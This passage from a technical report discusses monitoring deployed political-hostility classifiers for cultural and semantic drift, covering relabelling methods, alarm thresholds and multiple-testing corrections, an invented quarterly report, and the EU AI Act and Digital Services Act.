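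Even a consistent gap doesn't prove that the meaning is contested, because one group may not have heard of the coded sense. A team can test this by explaining the alleged meaning to all the annotators, with examples, and asking again. The gap should shrink if it came from ignorance, but probably won't if the groups disagree about what speakers intend. To run these comparisons, a team has to recruit annotators with different politics and record their views. Ferrando and colleagues balanced their groups by gender and LGBTQ+ identity, but they don't list political affiliation among the personal details they collected.

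### Changed texts or changed standards?

Sometimes people become readier to call posts hostile even though the posts themselves haven't become more hostile. Di Bonaventura and colleagues cite research by Vylomova and Haslam on how harm-related concepts have broadened over the past 50 years. A concept such as harassment can broaden to cover new kinds of behaviour or milder versions of the old kind. Reclaiming slurs has the opposite effect, making people less likely to label posts that contain them as offensive. Di Bonaventura and colleagues note that such shifts are notoriously hard to separate from changes in topic or word meaning, and they didn't try to separate them.

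An anchor set makes a partial separation possible. In the case of model updates, the team reran the system on old texts whose labels stayed fixed. Here it keeps the texts fixed and has current annotators label them again without seeing the old labels. Let $h(A,d)$ be the share of posts in set $d$ that annotators $A$ call hostile, with 0 for launch and 1 for now. The total change is

$$h(A_1,d_1)-h(A_0,d_0)=\big[h(A_1,d_0)-h(A_0,d_0)\big]+\big[h(A_1,d_1)-h(A_1,d_0)\big]$$

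The first bracket compares two groups of annotators on the same posts, so it measures the change in standards. The second compares old and new posts by the current standard.

Suppose the launch annotators labelled 60 of 1,000 posts hostile, and current annotators label 90 of 1,000 new posts hostile. When the current annotators relabel the old posts, they call 80 of them hostile. Two points of the three-percentage-point rise therefore come from annotators applying the label more readily. Only one comes from the posts, and with samples of this size it could easily be chance. Without an anchor set, a team might have reported that hostility had risen by half.

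The direction of the changes also helps distinguish a real shift from inconsistent labelling. Suppose 30 of the old posts moved from harmless to hostile and 10 moved the other way. If people were merely inconsistent, the two numbers should be about equal, but the gap of 20 is more than three times its standard error. If the concept has broadened to include milder behaviour, most of the 30 should be borderline posts. Because broadening can take decades, the team should always compare the new labels with those from launch. Comparing each year only with the previous one could make every step look negligible.

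The new annotators may also differ from the old ones in age, politics or training, and those differences would look like a change in social norms. Recruiting them in the same way helps, as does having some of the original annotators repeat the task. The instructions also need to stay the same. Card and colleagues' second round of immigration coding is the nearest published example of relabelling an old set, but they revised their guidelines between rounds, so any change in the labels could come from the new guidelines, new attitudes or both.

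Relabelling is least reliable for words that have changed meaning, because current annotators, like current models, may read today's insult into an innocent old post. The post's label will then change even if nobody's standard for hostility has. A team can check for this by measuring label changes separately for posts with and without watchlist terms. It can also show half of the annotators each post's date and a note on what the disputed term meant at the time. If those annotators return to the old labels, the word's meaning has changed, but if their labels still differ from the old ones, the standard has probably changed.

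## How should a deployed system be monitored and its drift reported?

A team should use automatic indicators to choose which posts people label, and use those labels to judge whether the system has got worse. A named person then has to decide what to do. Much of the work is deciding beforehand how often to check, who responds to each kind of alarm, and how much worse the system must get before the team stops it from making decisions.

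No accepted standard exists for monitoring deployed systems. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and published in March as NIST AI 800-4, draws on three workshops and 87 papers. It sorts monitoring into six categories: functionality (whether the system still works as intended), operations (whether the service is consistent), human factors (whether the system is transparent to people and of high quality), security (whether it is safe from attack and misuse), compliance (whether it follows the relevant laws and rules) and large-scale impacts (whether it promotes human flourishing).

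Cultural drift falls mostly under functionality, where Rao and colleagues list three barriers: teams struggle to detect drift and falling performance, they lack "ground truth" (reliably correct labels to check against), and tracking performance over long periods takes a lot of work. Rao and colleagues also identify gaps in methods for comparing models and in agreed baselines and thresholds. One participant asked whether "continuous" really means continuous. The document records these problems but doesn't recommend procedures for solving them.

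### A baseline and a schedule

Before launch, the team should run a time-ordered test and record recall and the false-alarm rate separately for each language, type of speaker and genre. It should also save everything it will need for later comparisons: the anchor set and its labels, the annotators' instructions, the model version, the prompt and policy, the share of hostile uses for each watchlist term, and the frame shares for each issue. It should write down its tolerance, the largest loss it will accept, before launch too, because after seeing the results it may be tempted to choose a tolerance that the system already meets.

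The schedule below is a starting point for a moderation system. No experiment has compared schedules like this one, so a team should adjust the intervals as it learns how quickly its system's errors grow.

| When | What to check | Who decides | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | Faulty input, model version, anchor-set score, share of posts flagged | Engineer on duty | Fix the fault or restore the old model version |
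| Weekly | New words, changed contexts of watchlist terms, frame shares | Language analyst | Investigate by ordering labels for a targeted sample |
| Monthly | Labels for a random sample and for samples of watchlist terms | Head of monitoring | Relabel and retrain, or send some posts to people |
| Quarterly | Expert and community review, relabelled anchor posts, new minimal pairs, appeals | Policy lead, advised by a review panel | Revise the policy, prompt or watchlist |
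| At any time | A serious incident, or a labelled loss beyond the tolerance | Duty manager | Suspend a use |

Monthly labeling is the main expense. A random sample of 340 posts is enough to detect a fall in accuracy from 85% to 80%, and labeling 25 uses of each of 40 watchlist terms adds 1,000 posts. If two people each spend a minute on every post, this takes about 45 person-hours a month per language.

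The head of monitoring shouldn't answer to whoever has to meet the system's growth or cost targets. Workshop participants told Rao and colleagues that competitive pressure discourages monitoring, and that the plan for responding to a detected anomaly is often unclear.

### From a measured loss to a response

A team should act on a measured loss of accuracy when the loss exceeds the tolerance by more than chance can explain. Dolin and colleagues propose this rule for medical AI, and it resembles the alarm that Podkopaev and Ramdas use for labelled data. Suppose accuracy was 88% at launch, measured on a large sample, and the tolerance is a loss of five points. If accuracy on 340 recent posts is 78%, the estimated loss is ten points and its lower confidence bound is 6.3, which is above the tolerance, so the team should act. If accuracy is 82%, the estimated loss is six points but the lower bound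 is only 2.6. The true loss could be anywhere from under three points to over nine, so the team should label more posts before deciding.

Dolin and colleagues propose testing first whether the data have changed, and testing performance only if they have. This reduces the number of labels needed, but a first test that uses only unlabelled posts can miss a change in meaning, and the team would then not test performance. Dolin and colleagues also describe a first-stage test for concept drift, but it needs labels. The team should therefore take the random sample every month, even if no indicator has raised an alarm.

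The response depends on the cause. If the anchor score fell when the provider updated the model, the engineer should restore the old version if it is still available. If people are discussing new subjects under unchanged rules, the team should label recent posts and retrain, since fresh labels have helped far more than extra pretraining. If a phrase has changed its meaning, the team also has to relabel or remove the old examples that contain it. With a prompted model, this means correcting the retrieved examples as well as the written policy.

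A change in the annotators' standards calls for more caution. If current annotators label more of the old anchor posts hostile, retraining on their labels would make the platform's rules stricter without anyone having decided to do so. The policy lead should decide which standard applies before the system is retrained.

Some errors have no quick technical fix because a post's meaning depends on a thread or speaker the system has no data on. The team can send those posts to human reviewers. If there are too many to review, or the harm is serious, the duty manager should suspend the affected use, but can leave the rest of the system running. A platform could stop automatic removals on one topic but still use the scores to order its review queue. A government department could have officials read every consultation response on one theme, and a research group could end its published series of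 party positions at the date the errors began.

### Forty indicators, two false alarms

If a team tests 40 independent indicators at the 5% level and nothing has changed, it will get two false alarms per round on average and has an 87% chance of at least one. With weekly rounds, that is about 104 false alarms a year, and staff who have to investigate them will soon stop taking alarms seriously.

The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each indicator needs a p-value below 0.00125. This keeps the chance of any false alarm in a round below 5%, but it misses many real changes. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It ranks the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest rank $k$ for which

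$$p_{(k)}\le\frac{k}{m}\,q$$

The team then treats the first $k$ indicators as alarms. If the tests are independent, at most a share $q$ of the alarms will be false on average. Suppose the five smallest of 40 p-values are 0.0004, 0.003, 0.006, 0.012 and 0.03, and $q$ is 10%. The first three fall below their limits of 0.0025, 0.005 and 0.0075, so those indicators become alarms. The fourth and fifth exceed their limits of 0.010 and 0.0125. Bonferroni's method would flag only the first indicator, while an uncorrected test would flag all five.

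Drift indicators are rarely independent, because one news event can change vocabulary, frames and topics together. They also produce new results every week. Dolin and colleagues point to a method for each problem. SAFFRON controls the share of alarms that are false across a continuing stream of tests. The e-BH procedure adapts Benjamini–Hochberg to use e-values instead of p-values, and it controls that share even when indicators move together.

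None of these corrections distinguishes a harmless change, such as a surge of election posts, from a harmful one. A team should therefore have evidence that an indicator predicts labelled errors before letting it trigger anything more than a closer look.

Suppose an indicator raises alarms about 30 watchlist terms. The team labels posts containing those terms and finds that the classifier has got worse on 12 of the terms. It does the same for 30 terms without an alarm and finds a decline on three. The rate of decline is 40% with an alarm and 10% without one, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance, so the indicator is worth keeping to help choose which terms to check. An alarm alone still isn't a reason to retrain, since the classifier handled 18 of the 30 terms with alarms as well as before. Without the comparison group, the team wouldn't know whether the indicator did better than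 picking terms at random.

I would allow one exception to this rule.

If a phrase may be a coded call for violence or voter intimidation, the team should send posts containing it to human reviewers immediately and check the evidence afterwards.

### Elections and crises

Monthly checks can be too slow when the news changes suddenly, as it did for the German newspaper's classifier at the start of the pandemic. Participants in the NIST workshops asked whether dates or events should determine when to monitor, and for political text both probably should.

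Election dates are usually known in advance, so the team can prepare. About two months before the vote, it should take a new baseline and recruit reviewers who know the parties, regions and languages involved. If it has records from the previous campaign, it should compare the current campaign with that one instead of with a quiet month. From the new baseline until the result is settled, it should label random samples weekly and review new terms daily. It should avoid changing the model or prompt in the final weeks unless it finds a serious fault, because a change would make any new errors harder to explain.

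In a crisis, such as a terrorist attack or the fall of a government, the duty manager should be able to start the same routine without waiting for an indicator. The manager also needs the authority to suspend a use of the system at night or on a weekend. Afterwards, the team should remove temporary terms from the watchlist so that it doesn't keep checking words that nobody uses any more.

### When the reviewers change

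All these checks rely on human labels, but reviewers' accuracy changes too. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. They correctly identified 82.7% of healthy cases in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. Mou and colleagues also found nine image annotators whose accuracy fell by more than ten points between the first and second halves of a session, although they had passed their project's attention checks.

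Their paper concerns learning to defer, in which a system either labels a case itself or passes it to a person. In the ideal version, the system defers text $x$ at time $t$ when

$$P_t(\text{reviewer is correct}\mid x)\;\ge\;\max_y P(y\mid x)$$

The right-hand side is the probability of the most likely label. Earlier methods treated the reviewer's accuracy as fixed. Mou and colleagues let that accuracy vary with time and, in one version, with the reviewer's recent record.

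They tested this on 24,783 tweets labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither, with simulated reviewers. Accuracy rose from 90.7% to 92.1% when the reviewer steadily got worse, from 91.1% to 92.5% when the reviewer improved and then tired, and from 93.0% to 93.9% when the reviewer improved with practice. The gains are useful, but the simulation treated every tweet as equally difficult to review and never changed the correct labels.

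Cultural drift would cause two problems for such a system. First, if a slogan has become a taunt, the classifier may still be 95% confident that it is harmless, so the system will rarely pass it to a person. Posts with disputed terms should therefore go to people whatever the classifier's confidence. Second, a reviewer's record depends on reference labels, which can be out of date. The first reviewer to recognise the taunt would seem to be making mistakes, and the system would rely less on the person who understood the posts best. A panel should settle disagreements about watchlist terms before anyone counts them as errors.

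A team can measure ordinary fatigue by mixing posts with agreed labels into the review queue and comparing accuracy early and late in a shift. If accuracy falls, shorter sessions are an obvious remedy. Mou and colleagues warn that employers could use such records to monitor individual workers, and they recommend using them only to decide when to defer. Averages by hour and language are enough for drift reports.

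### Incidents, appeals and audits

An incident process handles individual failures too serious to wait for the next sample, such as the removal of a candidate's posts during a campaign. Staff should first save the post, its context, the score, the model version and the prompt, then correct the decision and search for similar cases. Once they know the cause, they should add the case to a permanent test set and check later whether the error has returned. Zaghouani, whose matrix covers appeals and corrections, argues that someone must have clear authority to change models, thresholds and label definitions.

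Counts of incidents and appeals are poor estimates of how often a system is wrong. Participants in the NIST workshops said that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage, and that automated requests for feedback mostly get answers from unhappy users. Suppose a classifier wrongly removes 1,000 posts in each of two languages. If users appeal 20% of these removals in one language and 5% in the other, there will be 200 justified appeals in the first and 50 in the second, although the number of wrongful removals is the same. Hostile posts that the classifier missed may produce no appeals.

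One workable distinction between monitoring and auditing is that the team running the system monitors it continuously, while outsiders audit it at intervals and check the monitoring as well. An auditor should draw an independent sample from the logs, have other people label it, and check how staff responded to past alarms. The auditor can also run text from a past change, such as the arrival of pandemic vocabulary in March 2020, through the monitor and measure how long it takes to raise an alarm.

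### An invented quarterly report

The following invented report covers a hostility classifier on a fictional Swiss discussion platform from July to September 2026. Reviewers labelled 1,020 random posts in each language, of which 100 were hostile. Margins are 95% confidence intervals and treat the launch rates as exact.

| Group | Hostile posts found, at launch | Hostile posts found, now | Harmless posts flagged, at launch | Harmless posts flagged, now |
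|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 80% | 78% ± 8 | 5% | 5% ± 1 |
| French | 79% | 61% ± 10 | 5% | 6% ± 2 |
| Italian | 74% | 70% ± 9 | 7% | 8% ± 2 |
| Parties and candidates | 77% | 70% ± 14 | 5% | 9% ± 3 |
| Media and campaign groups | 78% | 65% ± 12 | 6% | 6% ± 2 |
| Other users | 78% | 71% ± 6 | 6% | 6% ± 1 |
| Replies to news | 80% | 75% ± 6 | 5% | 5% ± 1 |
| Campaign posts | 79% | 74% ± 10 | 5% | 6% ± 2 |
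| Satire | 66% | 48% ± 13 | 9% | 13% ± 3 |

| Item | Entry (invented) |
|---|---|
| Terms | French term F-17 was hostile in 3 of 25 uses in June and 14 of 25 in September. The classifier missed 12 of those 14. |
| Frames | The security frame rose from 22% to 31% (± 6) of party posts on asylum. Errors on these posts did not rise, so the team took no action. |
| Alarms | Indicators raised nine alarms. Labelled samples confirmed three. |
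| Incidents | On 9 September the classifier removed 14 posts in which candidates quoted F-17 to condemn it. Staff restored them within five hours. |
| Appeals | Users won 118 of 640 appeals (18%). The median correction took 19 hours, or 31 hours in French. One of six errors fixed last quarter came back. |
| Actions | The head of monitoring ordered new French labels and retraining, and sent posts with F-17 to French-speaking reviewers. The policy lead added a rule on quotation. The duty manager suspended automatic removal of satire. |

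The main problem is in French. The classifier found 209 of the 300 hostile posts, 24 fewer than it would have found at its launch rates, and 18 of those 24 extra misses were in French. The same posts appear in the breakdowns by speaker and genre, so some of the declines there are the French errors counted again. The report also gives the false-alarm rate separately, which shows a problem for candidates that a single accuracy figure could have hidden.

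Zaghouani sets a similar minimum for published studies, which should report results by language and genre, analyze errors tied to at least two culturally specific failures, and describe how people can contest and correct the results. In this example, the two failures are reading quotation as endorsement and reading satire literally.

### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after sale or launch. *Monitoring AI Systems In Production* (Gauci, 2026) summarises this duty as collecting and analysing performance data and using the findings in risk management. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act and took effect on July 27, keeps the requirement for a written monitoring plan. It also gives the European Commission until September 2, 2027 to publish guidance and a template, which the amendment's preamble describes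 as voluntary.

Few of the systems discussed here are likely to need such a plan. The Act's list of high-risk uses, Annex III, includes systems intended to influence the outcome of an election or how people vote. It excludes tools whose output doesn't reach voters directly, such as software for organising a campaign. A chatbot built to persuade voters would probably be covered, but an ordinary hate-speech filter, manifesto coder or consultation summariser probably wouldn't, because it isn't intended to influence votes. The Commission has issued draft guidelines on classification, according to *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss. These may make the boundary clearer.

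The rules for Annex III systems don't apply until December 2, 2027. The European Union postponed them from August 2026, citing delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, lists one published standard, on quality management, with the rest still under development.

A provider that first puts a type of system on the market before the deadline can also generally keep supplying it without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. This exemption makes sense for paperwork but is poorly suited to cultural drift, because an unchanged system can still lose accuracy.

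The Digital Services Act of 2022 matters more for moderation. Article 15 requires online services, except small ones, to publish a report on their content moderation at least once a year, with indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of any automated tools. Under Article 42, very large platforms must report twice a year and break these indicators down by official EU language. They must also assess risks to elections and civic debate and pay for independent audits. Under the amended AI Act, any examination of an AI system that is part of such a platform starts from those assessments and audits.

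Successive reports could show whether accuracy has changed, but the Act doesn't specify how to measure accuracy or require separate figures for political posts. A platform could report a stable average while its accuracy on one party's slogans fell sharply. If it counted only successful appeals as errors, it would leave out most of the violating posts the system missed and every wrongful removal that nobody contested. To make the figures comparable over time, platforms would need to publish their sampling method and sample sizes, and score the same anchor set in every report.

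### Cost, privacy, partisanship and secrecy

Cost is the most practical objection to monitoring. Participants told Rao and colleagues that organisations may avoid it because it is expensive. Monitoring is uncommon even in medicine. Dolin and colleagues cite a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US regulator had a plan for surveillance after launch. But a large platform can afford 45 hours a month, and a small newspaper could check fewer terms or label a sample each quarter. An organisation that can't afford even that can still use a classifier to order its review queue, but it has a much weaker case for letting the classifier remove political posts automatically.

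Monitoring political language raises a privacy problem because it can easily become monitoring of people's political opinions, which EU law treats as a special category of personal data. The amended AI Act allows organisations to process such data to detect and correct bias, but only when it is strictly necessary and other data, including anonymised or synthetic data, would not work. They must restrict access, keep the data from other parties and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends. This permission covers bias, so it wouldn't obviously justify a general database of users' views.

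A team can avoid much of the risk by grouping only public figures and organisations by party, as the invented report could do, and by publishing no results for very small groups. It can also remove names before annotators see the posts, but this makes annotation somewhat less accurate, since annotators often need to know who is speaking to recognise irony or a reclaimed slur. For those cases, a few trained reviewers could see the context under stricter access rules.

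The choice of indicators can also be partisan. A team may track one side's coded insults and overlook the other's, or a ministry may put criticism of the government on its watchlist. A team with no partisan intent may still track whatever is easiest to measure, which Rao and colleagues call the streetlight effect. One remedy is to have a panel of people from opposing parties and affected communities nominate terms. The team then applies the same test of labelled error to every nomination and publishes how many it accepted from each group. The random sample is a further check because it doesn't depend on anyone's list. Zaghouani warns against consulting communities without giving them meaningful control, so the panel should be able to add a term or demand an investigation even if the team disagrees. These rules can make the choice fairer, but people will still disagree about what counts as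 hostile.

If the team publishes its watchlist, people who use the listed terms will learn which ones to abandon. The public report can instead give codes such as F-17, with error rates and the number of terms in each category, while auditors see the full list under a duty of confidentiality. The team can publish terms once they fall out of use. Full secrecy would be unfair to users who meant a phrase innocently, so the platform should tell anyone whose post it removes which phrase was at issue and let them appeal. Determined groups will piece together part of the list from these notices, so the team should keep looking for new terms and not rely on the old list staying secret.
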